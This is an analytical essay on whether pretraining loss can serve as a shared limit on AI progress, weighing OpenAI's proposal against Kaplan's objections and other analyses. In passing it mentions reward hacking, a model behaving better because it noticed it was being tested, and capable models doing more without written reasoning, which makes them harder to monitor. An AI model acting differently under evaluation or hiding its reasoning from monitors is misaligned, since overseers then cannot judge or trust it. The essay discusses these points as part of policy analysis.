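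Measuring loss requires no prompt, worked examples, harness or answer extraction, so most of the settings that distort benchmark comparisons disappear. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, still affects the result. Suppose A's developer changes the tokenizer so that the same text becomes four tokens, and A still gives the whole text a probability of 1/16. Its total loss of 2.77 is now spread over four tokens, so its loss per token is 0.69, equal to B's, although A predicts the text no better than before. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this effect.

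A model with lower loss can also be right less often, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. In a contrived case, one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.001 the tenth time, for a loss of 0.79. Another always gives the right token 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, for a loss of 0.71. The second model has the lower loss, but its first choice is always wrong. Real language models trained in similar ways are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows that loss and accuracy are slightly different measures.

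### OpenAI's proposal and its thirteen models

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, including common limits that companies would cross only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. 机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons: loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later training stage that might itself be risky.

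OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, and that of an unreleased model from November was 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

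Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If it kept falling at the later rate from the November model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

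The ECI did not speed up nearly as much over the same period. A threshold for the pace of progress would therefore have been crossed in early 2026 if it used OpenAI's losses, but might not have been if it used the index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR suggests that the measures may have diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models could then predict text equally well and still gain different amounts from long reasoning. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

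Other explanations concern OpenAI or its test. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the break coincides with a model that combined two years of research, so the steep fall could be OpenAI catching up. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, the loss per token goes up, which would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the early line too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the test text as small.

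Anthropic's losses give a rough check on these explanations. According to figures in 机器之心, they fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November, they fell at about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times the earlier rate and far less than seven times. These few data points cannot prove much, but they fit gw's view that a good part of the sudden break was specific to OpenAI.

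### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit. The first difficulty is comparing loss across companies. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article on the post, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, not their levels.

Even a comparison of slopes depends on whether the regulator uses absolute or percentage changes. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.172 between GPT-4o and its November model, while Anthropic's fell by 0.054 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its November model. In absolute terms, OpenAI appears to have improved about three times as much, but each fall is 19% of the starting value, so the two companies' percentage improvements are equal.

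The percentages may also mislead because no model can predict code perfectly. Programmers choose some names and comments arbitrarily, so the loss cannot fall below a certain floor. If the floor for OpenAI's text were 0.6, its models would have removed more than half of the avoidable loss since GPT-4o. If it were 0.3, they would have removed just over a quarter. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the proposal's weaknesses.

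Kaplan's second objection is that loss does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The figures on Anthropic's internal index make the point well:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
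| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The two news accounts agree on these numbers apart from rounding. The three Sonnet models gained over 10 points without any visible change in loss. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's index has its own weaknesses, but they alone are unlikely to explain a 12-point gap, and reasoning models also outperform GPT-4o on many public benchmarks.

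The third problem is manipulation, since a developer under a limit has an incentive to make its loss look high. 机器之心 reports several ways to do this without necessarily weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) declines at the end, adding a second training objective, or using test data in an unfamiliar format. Customers never see the loss, so raising it does not hurt sales. Kaplan argues that a developer could lower its score on an index such as the ECI only by selling a worse product or by lying, which an audit would be more likely to catch.

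A plain harness and a short output limit would also lower an index score. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves and show that the score is too low. They cannot do this without the company's permission if the company uses the model only internally, which is the case that most concerns people worried about automated research.

Kaplan fears that a limit on loss alone would push companies to train smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together found less misaligned behaviour in those with stronger base models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. However,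 OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with an index measured after all training, tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would test unreleased models. Companies might also wait some days before using a new internal model for research on AI capabilities, to allow time to assess it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A combination is harder to manipulate than any one measure, but it needs a rule for when the measures disagree, as the loss and the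 index did in 2026.

### The case for a flawed limit

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept most of the objections but still support loss limits. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They considered a simple version in which companies would not train any model to a lower loss for at least the next few months, and they think it would help, though less than other ways of slowing down.

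Their example of manipulation is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that immediately. Subtler changes are harder to judge because a company might have good technical reasons for them, as with a switch to predicting several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch the worst abuses and that the companies could amend the standard as new abuses appeared.

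They worry more about an overhang. If companies keep discovering better training methods during the pause without using them in large runs, a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly, and a thief could take the methods elsewhere. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They still argue that the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress, and that the limit might last.

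How much a limit would slow progress depends on how far models can improve without a better base model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At equal loss, models improved by 6.9 ECI points a year, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result applies to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. The slowdown could also be smaller because companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into later training than the companies in the sample did.

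Larsen and colleagues would see this as making the limit incomplete, but not harmful. I expect their argument to hold for an agreement meant to buy time. It is much less convincing for a rule that decides whether a particular model is safe to release, because the rule would clear the next model like o3.

### What a shared text and an outside adjudicator would fix

Both measures reduce the comparability problem, but they replace a large part of it with new sources of variation. Loss depends on the choice of test text and tokenizer instead of the choice of prompt, harness and grader. An index averages over many harnesses and prompts, but its value depends on the mix of benchmarks and on who supplied the scores.

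The problems with text and tokenizer look solvable. Ivanov measured every model on the same nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all more recent than the models' training data, and adjusted the losses so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Results on the three broad mixes of text correlated strongly, and the main estimate hardly changed between them, but results on individual datasets agreed less well. A shared test should therefore draw on many kinds of text, unlike the two companies' tests, which used only their own code.

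Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a dataset fairly easily. Companies would still have to let the third party test their base models, which they rarely release. Leaked test text would be less of a danger than it is for benchmarks, because memorising it would lower a model's loss and make the model look more capable, which a developer under a limit wants to avoid.

Pachocki's proposal does not specify an adjudicator, and the dataset would not be enough without one. Someone has to check the training code and data for signs of manipulation and decide what counts as manipulation. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. For example, if the developer had left out the usual final decline in the learning rate, the auditors could carry it out and measure the loss again.

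If a rule uses a capability index, an adjudicator could fix the list of benchmarks in advance, run them all itself and freeze the version of the fit. This would remove self-reported scores and most of the benefit of selective testing. The adjudicator would still have to choose between a shared harness and the best one for each model. To limit internal use, it would also need access to the model before that use began.
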